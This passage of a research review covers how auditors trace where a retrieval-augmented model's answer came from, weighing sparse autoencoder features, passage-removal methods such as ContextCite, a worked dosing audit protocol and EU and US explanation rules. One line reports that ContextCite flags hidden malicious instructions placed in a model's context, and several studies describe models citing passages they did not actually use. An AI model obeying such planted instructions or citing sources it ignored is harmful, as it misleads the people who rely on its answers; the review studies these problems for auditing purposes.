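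They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with parts of the dictionary fixed at random values. A "frozen decoder" keeps random feature directions, while a "frozen encoder" keeps random weights for detecting features. A "soft-frozen" decoder lets each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stays at 0.8 or more. These are some of their results, for JumpReLU in the first row and BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, in the others:

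| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Accuracy of one feature at detecting a concept | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The last row is RAVEL, a test in which a successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people in Paris speak French.

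Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their baselines match trained SAEs is only partly true. The soft-frozen decoder comes closest, but it is far from random. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which leaves training free to choose up to 36 per cent of the direction's squared length (1 − 0.8²). A soft-frozen direction can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with a concept unrelated to its starting point, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen dictionaries are cleaner controls, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

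The result for detecting concepts is more worrying, because random directions did as well as learned ones. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in dictionaries with 73,728 features, some will match a concept by chance. Suppose an auditor looks for a feature that is active on five records of kidney patients and inactive on five healthy ones. If each feature were active on half of all records at random, about 72 would pass (73,728 / 2¹⁰). With ten records of each kind, the expected number falls to 0.07. Anyone who finds a "kidney" feature by searching a dictionary should therefore test that feature on records they didn't use in the search.

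Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. They did not test transcoders, which could do better or worse. Transcoders also have faults of their own, as shown by the toy example in which one memorised a repeated input.

### Two training runs, two dictionaries

SAE training starts from random weights. If its dictionary listed the features the model really uses, a second run with different starting weights should find the same ones.

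Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired up the features of two SAEs and required each pair to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both encoder and decoder weights. Only 30 per cent of features had a counterpart in the second run for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, and 42 per cent did for Pythia 160M, with about 33,000. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others.

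Features without a counterpart in another run can still look meaningful. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature's closest match in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages. A legal auditor with only the other run's dictionary would not have known such a feature was possible.

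Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and a typical feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. The figure is this high partly because they used a smaller dictionary and compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

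The unstable features also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active, but removing the unstable features still changed reconstruction and next-word prediction only slightly. The unstable features of different runs also occupied much the same region of the activation space, though the runs seem to divide it differently.

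Two auditors with separately trained dictionaries could therefore produce different traces of the same answer. One might find a step labelled "reduced kidney function" where the other finds "abnormal laboratory value" and "chronic illness". Both could adequately describe the same activity. But if only one trace links the patient's record to the dose, the link may depend on the dictionary. The share attributed to each passage could also differ, because researchers calculate it from the features' weights.

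If both auditors downloaded the same published dictionary, they would get the same features, but this would hide how much the features depend on the training seed. Comparing dictionaries from one published set may not reveal this dependence either, because they may all have started from the same seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that this was true of every SAE in the first Gemma Scope.

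### Width and sparsity

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed information, while others could replace features it already had. The researchers also trained an SAE on the feature directions of another SAE and found that many of these directions were combinations of features from a smaller SAE.

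There is therefore no single correct list of features. A graph might show one kidney feature at one width and separate features for dialysis, creatinine and eGFR at another, so the number of steps in a trace depends partly on the width the researcher chooses. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a width that suits the task, unless researchers find a different method that does identify a single correct list.

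Sparsity can cause a more serious problem by making one feature mix two concepts. Suppose kidney disease has the direction (1, 0) and old age has the direction (0, 1). Half of the patient records mention kidney disease alone, half mention both, and the SAE can use only one feature per record. If that feature points at kidney disease, the squared error is 0 for the first kind of record and 1 for the second, an average of 0.5. If it tilts toward old age, to (0.89, 0.45), the error is 0.2 for both, so training would produce the tilted feature.

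Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that an SAE learns features that mix concepts whenever it has too few active features and the underlying concepts are correlated. In one toy model, 11 of 50 known features were active on average. An SAE limited to 5 active features learned mixed ones and had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Choosing the SAE with the lower error would therefore mean choosing the wrong features.

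Real models have no correct dictionary to compare with, so the researchers measured how much the feature directions overlap. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply when the number of active features fell below roughly 200. SAEs with about 200 active features also did best at classifying text. Many published SAEs have fewer than 100, even for large models.

If a feature mixes kidney function with age, the swap test for the dosing answer could give a misleading result. Replacing "reduced kidney function" with "normal kidney function" might also make the model represent the patient as younger, and the dose could change for that reason. Sparser dictionaries make shorter graphs, which are easier to read, but their features are more likely to mix concepts. The best sparsity may well differ between transcoders and SAEs.

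### Features that miss their own concept

Even a good "reduced kidney function" feature may be inactive for some patients with reduced kidney function. One known cause is absorption. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from earlier work, in which a feature for words that start with L may fail to activate on "lion" because a more specific "lion" feature is active.

The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to merge a general feature into a more specific one. If a record shows that the patient is on dialysis, the SAE could activate both a kidney feature and a dialysis feature, or it could build the kidney direction into the dialysis feature and activate only that one. With a penalty of 0.1 for each active feature, the second option lowers the total penalty by 0.1 without making the reconstruction worse.

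An auditor who checks only the kidney feature would then find it inactive and might conclude that passage 1 had no influence. A full attribution graph would still contain the dialysis feature, but the auditor would have to notice that it also represents reduced kidney function. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their SAEs, which they trained on MLP layers, but they caution that the existing test may not detect it there. It is therefore unclear how much absorption affects transcoders.

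Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured such misses regardless of their cause. They gave GPT-4.1 mini texts that activate a feature and had it write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

In a Gemma Scope SAE with 1 million features, 1,347 of the tested features had labels that scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Human raters judged 79 per cent of the new texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of those that did activate it, so poor-quality texts do not explain the failures.

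Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with 1 million. If a trace needs three features to be active, each with a sensitivity of 0.86, and their misses are independent, all three will be active only 64 per cent of the time. The averages leave out rare features and features that stop working when researchers cut the text to a short snippet, which together made up 79 per cent of features in the largest dictionaries. Specialised medical and legal concepts are likely to be among the rare ones, so an auditor can't assume these averages apply to them.

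### Whether the model needs the feature

A feature can be stable, sensitive and well labelled without affecting the answer. Deleting it while the model runs tests its effect directly. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ran this test on features that respond to a single word and its variants, because their meaning is easy to verify. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, dictionary and layer, deleting these features lowered the word's logit significantly more than deleting random features of similar strength.

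The average effects were often small. For ordinary nouns, the logit fell by 0.063, which lowers the odds of the word by about 6 per cent if nothing else changes. For numbers, it fell by 0.522, which lowers the odds by about 41 per cent and is encouraging for work on doses and financial figures. But the experiment measured whether the model would predict the same word next, at the places where the feature was active. It doesn't show whether the feature for "17" in a guideline is needed for a dose that the model writes hundreds of tokens later.

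Other features may also compensate for the deleted ones. With Llama Scope dictionaries, the word kept roughly its old rank among the model's predictions after 96 to 98 per cent of deletions, compared with 62 to 71 per cent for Gemma Scope on the Gemma 2 models. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how each group trained its dictionaries. However, they tested Llama Scope only on Llama-based models, so the difference may also come from the models. The effects of deletion still differed between two families of dictionary tested on the same Gemma models and the same words.

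Compensation can lead to a false negative. If a second feature carries the same finding, an auditor might delete the kidney feature, see no change in the dose and wrongly conclude that the patient's record did not affect it. Deleting all the related features together would reduce this risk but make side effects more likely.

Liu and Deng found that deleting a feature had a much larger effect when its weights pointed to a coherent group of output words. Deleting these features changed the logit of each feature's main word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for comparable features without a coherent group. They used the text on which each feature was most active, so the effects in an ordinary answer would probably be smaller.

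### Linear probes

Even a feature that passes these tests may not be the best tool. The standard comparison is with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's raw activations to recognise one concept. The probe needs labelled examples but no dictionary.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with supervised baselines, which learn from labelled examples, on more than 100 classification tasks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who reused those tasks, say that the SAEs did worse. Korznikov and colleagues also cite negative results from Google DeepMind (Smith and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that SAEs underperform in practical applications.

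Scores on SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests, can't settle whether learned features beat random and simple baselines. Korznikov and colleagues took several of their measures from it, including the one on which random directions did as well as learned ones. Cho and colleagues add that SAEBench does not directly measure whether the model needs a feature.

Simple baselines can also match SAE features on RAG tasks. RAGLens's classifier did about as well on raw activations as on SAE features when it could use many dimensions, and a simple difference of average activations steered Gemma 2 2B between answering from the passage and answering from memory as well as SpARE did. If an auditor only wants to know whether the model represented a patient's reduced kidney function, a probe trained on labelled patient records is the obvious first choice, because using a less accurate feature would mean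 misjudging more answers for no benefit.

A probe doesn't show how the model got from the passage to the answer. For example, it may detect reduced kidney function in an activation even if the model never used that information. It also can't replace an MLP layer as a transcoder does, so it doesn't provide the intermediate steps of an attribution graph. The comparisons with probes only test concept detection, so they leave open whether dictionaries are the best way to trace a path between concepts.

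### What dictionaries can do that probes cannot

Defenders of SAEs reply that a probe can find only concepts someone has named in advance. Tian and colleagues write that SAEs can be used to find unexpected information in a model's activations and for open-ended exploration of training data. In the preeclampsia case, the graph also showed features for gallbladder disorders, which a researcher using only a preeclampsia probe would have missed. Someone investigating a wrong dose has a similar problem, because they don't yet know which step failed.

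This is a good reason to use a dictionary to suggest explanations, but a weaker reason to trust them. The absence of a "paediatric dose" feature also can't show that the model ignored the patient's age, because each training run misses some features that other runs find. One sensible procedure would be to find a candidate step with a dictionary and then train a probe for that concept on new, labelled records.

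Newer training methods also reduce some of these faults. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and used them as the starting point for a short training run. The resulting dictionaries were more stable, reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones, and remained competitive on SAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that, in a toy model, Anthropic's procedure for training JumpReLU SAEs tended to settle near the correct sparsity over a wide range of settings.

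But an SAE that does better on one measure can do worse on another. TopK was by far the best at recovering the known directions in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, yet Paulo and Belrose found it less stable across seeds than older ReLU SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones to scale better, still lost sensitivity as they grew. No single score covers all these faults, so the particular features in a trace still need to be tested, even when they come from a better dictionary.

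### What a provenance claim should report

Suppose an auditor claims that the assistant used the kidney finding in passage 1 to choose between the guideline's two invented limits, 34 mg and 17 mg. A careful report would give results like these, which are also invented, for 50 new records of patients with reduced kidney function and 50 healthy ones:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Type and width of the dictionary, number of active features, and reconstruction error on these prompts | Transcoders with 16,000 features per layer, 120 active; 25% error |
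| How often the feature is active when the concept is present, and when it is absent | 44 of 50 kidney records; 3 of 50 healthy ones |
| The best feature that the same search finds in a randomised model or dictionary | 29 of 50 kidney records; 17 of 50 healthy ones |
| A linear probe for the same concept | 49 of 50 kidney records; 1 of 50 healthy ones |
| How often a dictionary with another seed, width and sparsity gives the same step | 41 of 50 kidney records |
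| How often swapping the feature changes 17 mg to 34 mg, with attention free to change | 38 of 50 kidney records |
| The same swap with random features of similar strength | 1 of 50 kidney records |

These results make the probe the better way to detect the finding, but the swap is the evidence that the model used it. The auditor should count all 50 kidney records, including those where the graph was unreadable, because published case studies tend to leave such failures out. The report should call the route unresolved for the nine answers on which the two dictionaries disagree. It should not conclude that the model ignored passage 1 in the 12 answers that did not change after the swap.

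## Passage-removal experiments: did the cited document change the answer?

An auditor who has traced a dose in the assistant's answer to the patient's record can test that finding by deleting the record from the prompt and running the assistant again. This takes only a few extra runs and doesn't require a dictionary of features. It measures how much the answer depends on a passage, regardless of the intermediate steps, but it can miss a passage that the model clearly used.

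### Leaving out one passage

Leave-one-out influence is the fall in the answer's log-odds when a researcher removes one passage and keeps the rest:

influence of passage i = log-odds(answer, all passages) − log-odds(answer, all passages except i)

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose "20 mg" has a probability of 0.90 with all passages in the prompt and 0.15 without the guideline. The log-odds fall from 2.2 to −1.7, so the guideline's influence is about 3.9.

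Now suppose the retriever returns two copies of the guideline. Removing either copy leaves the probability at 0.89, so each copy has an influence of only about 0.1. The guideline still determines the answer, because removing both copies lowers the probability to 0.15.

One solution is to group passages that contain the same information and remove each group together. Exact copies are easy to find, but a textbook that gives the same limit in other words is not. The model's parametric memory can also contain the information, and removing passages from the prompt does not erase it there.

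Shapley values, which come from game theory, don't require choosing groups. They average a passage's effect over every possible order of adding the passages. Whichever copy comes first raises the log-odds by 3.8, and the second raises them by 0.1, so each copy gets about 1.95, half of the full 3.9. The even split is a convention, since the model may have read only one copy and ignored the other.

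Computing exact Shapley values requires a run for every subset of passages, or 1,024 runs for ten passages. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call this amount of computation the main obstacle to using Shapley values in RAG.

### Random removals and a sparse fit

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, set the pattern for the current approach. It works like this:

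1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Create random versions of the context, in which each source has an even chance of staying.
3. For each version, calculate the probability that the model would write the original statement, and convert it to log-odds.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sources stayed.

With v = 1 for a source that stayed and v = 0 for one that didn't, the linear model is:

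log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The weights w are the sources' scores. The fit uses LASSO, a kind of regression that sets most weights to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with a context of 98 sentences, 32 random versions were enough, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98 runs.

Such a model, fitted to all four combinations of the two guideline copies, gives each copy a weight of about 2.0 before any shrinkage from LASSO. That is much better than 0.1. But the model predicts a probability of 0.31 with neither copy, when the real figure is 0.15, because a linear model can't represent one copy being nearly as good as two.

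Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on answers and summaries by Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the original statement fell. They also checked whether the summed scores of the remaining sentences correctly ranked the effects of random removals, a test called the linear datamodeling score. With 32 versions of the context, ContextCite consistently matched or beat leave-one-out, text similarity, gradients and attention weights. Attention weights came close with Llama but did poorly with Phi-3-mini, so they aren't a reliable substitute for removing a passage. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time.

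These tests show that ContextCite predicts the effect of removal well. They don't show whether removal identifies where an answer came from.

In long answers, ContextCite can understate a document's influence, because it scores a selected statement while keeping everything the model wrote before it. If the assistant first writes "Because the patient has reduced kidney function" and the auditor scores only the dose that follows, the kidney finding stays in the input after the auditor removes the patient's record, so the record will seem to matter less than it did. Scoring the whole answer avoids this.

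Newer methods try to reduce the computation required. In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li et al. (2026) compare the model's output with and without a sentence using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Their method doesn't need gradients or a fitted linear model, and they report better accuracy with much less computation than earlier methods. They also identify attention heads and MLP layers that seem responsible for using the context. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) mention two other successors, AttriBoT and SelfCite. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out with less computation, and SelfCite uses the effect of removal as a reward when training a model to cite.

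### Citations that follow the wording

Removing a passage measures its influence on the answer, but a citation can move even when the answer stays the same, as in the Joker example. Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. They gave it real user queries from the Natural Questions dataset, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, usually two to four words, and appended it to a different passage.

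Among the new answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12 per cent of the time when the passage was a random document, 57 per cent when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55 per cent when the model had cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan object that the last figure lacks a control, because a passage that the model already cites elsewhere will probably stay cited whatever anyone adds to it. In their own version of the test, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, all the answers cited such a passage without the added phrase, and 79 to 90 per cent did with it. When they counted only citations attached to the claim in question, the phrase attracted the citation in 11 to 20 per cent of cases.

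This objection doesn't affect the 57 per cent figure, because those passages were uncited to begin with. But Khan and Bhuyan found only 3 to 15 per cent for such passages. The studies used different models, prompts and ways of counting, so it is unclear which of these explains the gap. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that after the change, the passage contains the claim's words. A model that cites it could be following an instruction to answer from the passages.

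They also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and the experiment would probably have detected a change of about 7 percentage points. The researchers gave the agents fixed passages, so the result may not hold when the agents run their own searches.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* suggests why a few words can trigger a citation. The study used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, to find the attention heads and MLP layers that determine whether Llama 3.1 8B adds a citation. Its citations seem to depend heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the answer and the passage refer to the same entity.

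### Changing a value instead of deleting it

If the model has memorized the reduced dose, it can still answer "20 mg" after the guideline is deleted, even though it took the number from the guideline the first time. Changing the guideline's figure to 17 mg instead forces the model to choose between the guideline and its memory.

Abbas and colleagues used this method on five Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They found a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. They classed the original claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original number.

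By this definition, 1.2 per cent of claims came from memory in the smallest Qwen model, 13.3 per cent in the largest, and 15.7 per cent in Llama. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 per cent of the claims from memory carried a citation, a similar share to other claims.

The researchers then tested whether various methods could pick out the claims from memory by examining only the original answers. These are the average AUCs over the six models, where 0.5 is chance:

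| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's certainty at the disputed number when the passages are added | 0.79 |
| The same kind of comparison over the whole sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Keeping only the cited passage | 0.67 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.61 |
| Checking whether the passages support the claim | 0.51 |

ContextCite scored 0.507 on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the only model it was tested on. ContextCite measures how much a passage contributes to the probability of a claim, which can be small even when the model took the claim from the passage. The score therefore doesn't mean that ContextCite fails at its own task.

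The best method has a different weakness. It mostly detects what the model already knew, and knowing an answer is weak evidence that the model answered from memory. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could state 220 of the tested values without any passages, but it still followed the altered passage for 191 of them.

Changing a value has drawbacks too. A model might take the original figure from the passage but ignore an implausible replacement, and the researchers would then wrongly class the claim as coming from memory. The results suggest that this happens. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate of claims classed as memory rose from 4.6 per cent with dates shifted by 2 to 5 years to 16.3 per cent with shifts of 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of its answers, the largest Qwen model gave the passage's value but also gave the one from memory and disputed the source.

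Abbas and colleagues initially forgot to change the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates. A passage about the 2016 Olympics still had "2016" in its heading, so the model could read the right year there. An auditor who changes a dose should also check for the original dose in titles, tables and the question.

### Measuring correctness, citation and influence separately

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a system that reports three results for each answer: whether it is correct, whether its citations match the evidence that human annotators marked, and which passages influenced it. The study used 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, which typically require facts from two documents. For each question, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters received ten passages and could cite two.

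The model answered 53.5 per cent of the questions correctly. Its average citation score was 71.6 per cent, calculated by comparing the titles of the cited documents with those the annotators had marked. A title can match even if the model never used the document, so the score does not measure whether the cited documents influenced the answer.

The researchers switched off passage removal in the full evaluation because it would have required about 11 runs per question. They report influence for only one example, a question about whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the two right documents.

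Their software didn't provide token probabilities, so they removed each passage in turn, generated a new answer, and measured how much the text changed:

influence = 0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in the set of citations)

Each change is scored from 0 to 1. A passage counted as influential if its score reached a threshold set mainly by the median score for that question. By this rule, one of the two cited passages and seven of the eight uncited passages were influential. Faizan and Alharthi call this mismatch the "citation-influence gap".

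The example is weak evidence for such a gap. The average influence over the ten passages was 0.97 out of 1, so even the lowest score was at least about 0.65. Removing almost any passage changed nearly all the wording, including passages that had nothing to do with the question. The cited passage with "weak" influence was weak only compared with the others. The measure probably reflects how easily a small model rephrases its answer more than which facts it used. Repeating the test with irrelevant passages, or scoring only the word "yes", would show how much of the measured influence comes from the facts in the passages.

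The test can also miss a passage's influence. If removing a passage lowers the probability of "20 mg" from 0.9 to 0.6, the log-odds fall by 1.8, but a model that always picks the most likely answer will still give "20 mg". Faizan and Alharthi acknowledge that an unchanged answer doesn't prove that a passage had no influence.

### What removal and tracing each miss

Removing the patient's record can show that the answer depended on it, but not how. The model may have used the kidney result, the patient's age, or just the presence of a record. If it gives no dose without a record, removing the record will make "20 mg" much less likely even if the record's contents did not affect the number. Removing a passage also frees attention for the remaining passages, so the model may use them differently. Deleting only the kidney result changes less of the prompt and tests more specifically what the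 answer depended on.

An attribution graph does propose a route for the original run, but the route depends on the dictionary, and the graph holds attention fixed.

The two methods can therefore disagree even when neither is wrong. If there are two copies of the guideline, the model may attend to both. The graph would then give each a large share, even though removing either one would have almost no effect. If the patient's record only directs attention, it may have no share in the graph, but removing it may have a large effect. An auditor who sees the first pattern should look for duplicates or a remembered answer, and one who sees the second should examine the attention scores.

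No published study appears to have compared the passage shares from attribution graphs with the effects of passage removal. The closest evidence on features comes from tests that leave the prompt unchanged or edit it for only a few examples, as Xiong and colleagues did with RAGLens. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the scores researchers use to select SAE features with the effects of deleting those features. It proves that a feature's average activation does not determine the effect of deleting it. It also shows that a probe misses the effect entirely when the deletion is only at tokens the probe doesn't read. A score taken at the last token of the prompt could likewise miss what happened at a passage's tokens.

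The missing comparison would be easy to set up, because the linear datamodeling score works with any set of passage scores. A researcher could add up the graph's shares for the passages that remain after each random removal, then check whether the totals rank the removals in the same order as the probabilities of the original answer. Running ContextCite on the same prompts would show how much less accurate the graph is than ContextCite. Prompts with duplicate passages should form a separate group, since even a perfect graph would score poorly on them.

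### A joint protocol

Until someone has made that comparison, an auditor can combine the methods on each answer that matters. For the assistant that answered "20 mg", this could work as follows:

1. Find every passage and title that states the dose limit, and treat them as one group.
2. Build the attribution graph, examine the attention scores, and write down the suspected route before running any other test.
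3. Remove the guideline group, then separately the patient's record, and measure the change in log-odds each time.
4. Change 20 mg to 17 mg throughout the guideline group and generate a new answer.
5. Restore the original text and replace the "reduced kidney function" feature with "normal kidney function" inside the model.

The table shows the expected answers if the model has memorized a usual limit of 40 mg. The last row covers an assistant that answered 40 mg from the start.

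| Route | Guideline removed | Record removed | Guideline changed to 17 mg | Kidney feature swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step reasoning from the record and guideline | 40 mg, or 20 mg if it also remembers the reduced dose | 40 mg, or a question about the kidneys | 17 mg | 40 mg |
| Copying the only dose in the input | 40 mg, or 20 mg if it also remembers the reduced dose | 20 mg | 17 mg | 20 mg |
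| Kidney finding from the record, reduced dose from memory | 20 mg | 40 mg, or a question about the kidneys | 20 mg | 40 mg |
| Usual limit from memory | 40 mg | 40 mg | 40 mg | 40 mg |

Removing the guideline is the least informative test here, because a model that has memorized the reduced dose may still answer "20 mg" under any of the first three routes. Two tests, removing the record and changing the guideline, are together enough to tell those routes apart without access to the model's activations. An auditor with limited time should start with them.

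The feature swap adds evidence about what in the record mattered. If removing the record changes the dose but swapping the kidney feature doesn't, the model may have used something else in the record, or the auditor may have picked the wrong feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) has a good example of the control with random features. In one task, deleting nine selected features lowered accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent. Deleting nine other features, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, left accuracy at 93.6 per cent on average.

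A final test checks whether the passage affects the answer through the feature. The auditor deletes only the kidney result from the record, then sets the kidney feature back to its original strength at the remaining tokens. Suppose the deletion lowers the probability of "20 mg" from 0.90 to 0.30, and restoring the feature raises it to 0.80. The log-odds fall by 3.0 and then rise by 2.2, so restoring the feature reverses about 73 per cent of the drop. If restoring the feature reverses almost none of the drop, and matched random features do no better, the graph's route from the record to the dose is probably wrong or incomplete.

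## Medicine, finance and law: what explanations must show and what has been tested

A hospital that ran all these tests on a dosing answer would learn a good deal about how its assistant reached the dose. The main rules for medicine, lending and the courts require sources, reasons or records. They mostly do not cover the model's internal computation, and they do not clearly require anyone to investigate it.

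### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness or helping a court research the law. They also include AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, if the product needs an independent safety assessment. A bank's loan assistant would probably fall under Annex III, and the dosing assistant would fall under Annex I if it counted as a medical device that needs such an assessment. A research tool for law firms would usually fall under neither.

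Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can interpret the output and override it. It mentions interpretation tools that these people might use, but does not require systems to have them. This mention is the closest the three articles come to feature traces.

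None of the three applies yet. Standards and national authorities were not ready in time, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The National Law Review counts credit assessment among the uses with the earlier date. Medical devices have the later date, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The Commission can limit some of these duties for such products where product law already protects people equally well, and it has until August 2027 to specify which.

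According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right covers only Annex III systems, so a patient would not have it for a dosing assistant that is high-risk only as a medical device.

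It is unclear whether anyone can use this right today. The amended *Article 113* applies the Act from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions given in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the EU has postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so a lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk for this purpose until December 2027.

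Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc argues that it may have limited practical effect because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contains an equivalent right.

### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer in Austria a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit too low.

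The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

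An attribution graph with hundreds of nodes looks much like the step-by-step description that the Court rejected. The suggested alternative resembles changing a value in a passage and rerunning the assistant, which doesn't require a feature dictionary.

However, because the Court's test includes the word "actually", an easily readable account would still fail if it described factors that the system did not use. The company therefore has a reason to find out what its system did, even if the customer never sees the technical evidence.

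### Lending, bank supervision and clinical software in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B entitle rejected credit applicants to a statement of specific reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without elaborating.

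Bank supervisors want more detail, though for a different reader. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk that shaped how US banks validate their models. The agencies asked banks to assess whether a model's design is sound, monitor it in use, and compare its outputs with real outcomes. Where a vendor withholds details of its model, they suggested relying more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and observing the outputs). The guidance predates today's language models, so a bank should check which version its supervisor now applies and whether that version covers generative AI.

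In medicine, US law excludes some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition, applied by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so they don't have to rely primarily on the software. For the dosing assistant, the clinician would need to see the patient's kidney result, the guideline's limit and how the result leads to that limit. An answer that the model recalled and then matched to the guideline could still meet this condition, because the clinician checks whether the evidence supports the dose, not how the model produced it.

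| Rule | What it asks for | Does it require the model's internal computation? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Records, as automatic logs | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Information that lets the deployer interpret outputs | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People who can interpret and override outputs | No, though they may use interpretation tools |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Reasons, including the system's role | No |
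| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Reasons, as actually applied to the person's data | No, and a formula alone is not enough |
| US lending rules | Reasons, as specific factors actually considered | No |
| US bank guidance of 2011 | Records and tests of the model's design and results | Partly; it asks about the design but not for a trace of each output |
| FDA test for clinical software | Sources and reasons that a clinician can check | No |

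### Law: retrieval tools that still make errors

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of professional legal tools, put more than 200 legal questions to LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products that retrieve documents before answering. It counted an answer as a hallucination if the answer was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17 per cent of questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33 per cent, and GPT-4, which had no retrieval, on about 43 per cent.

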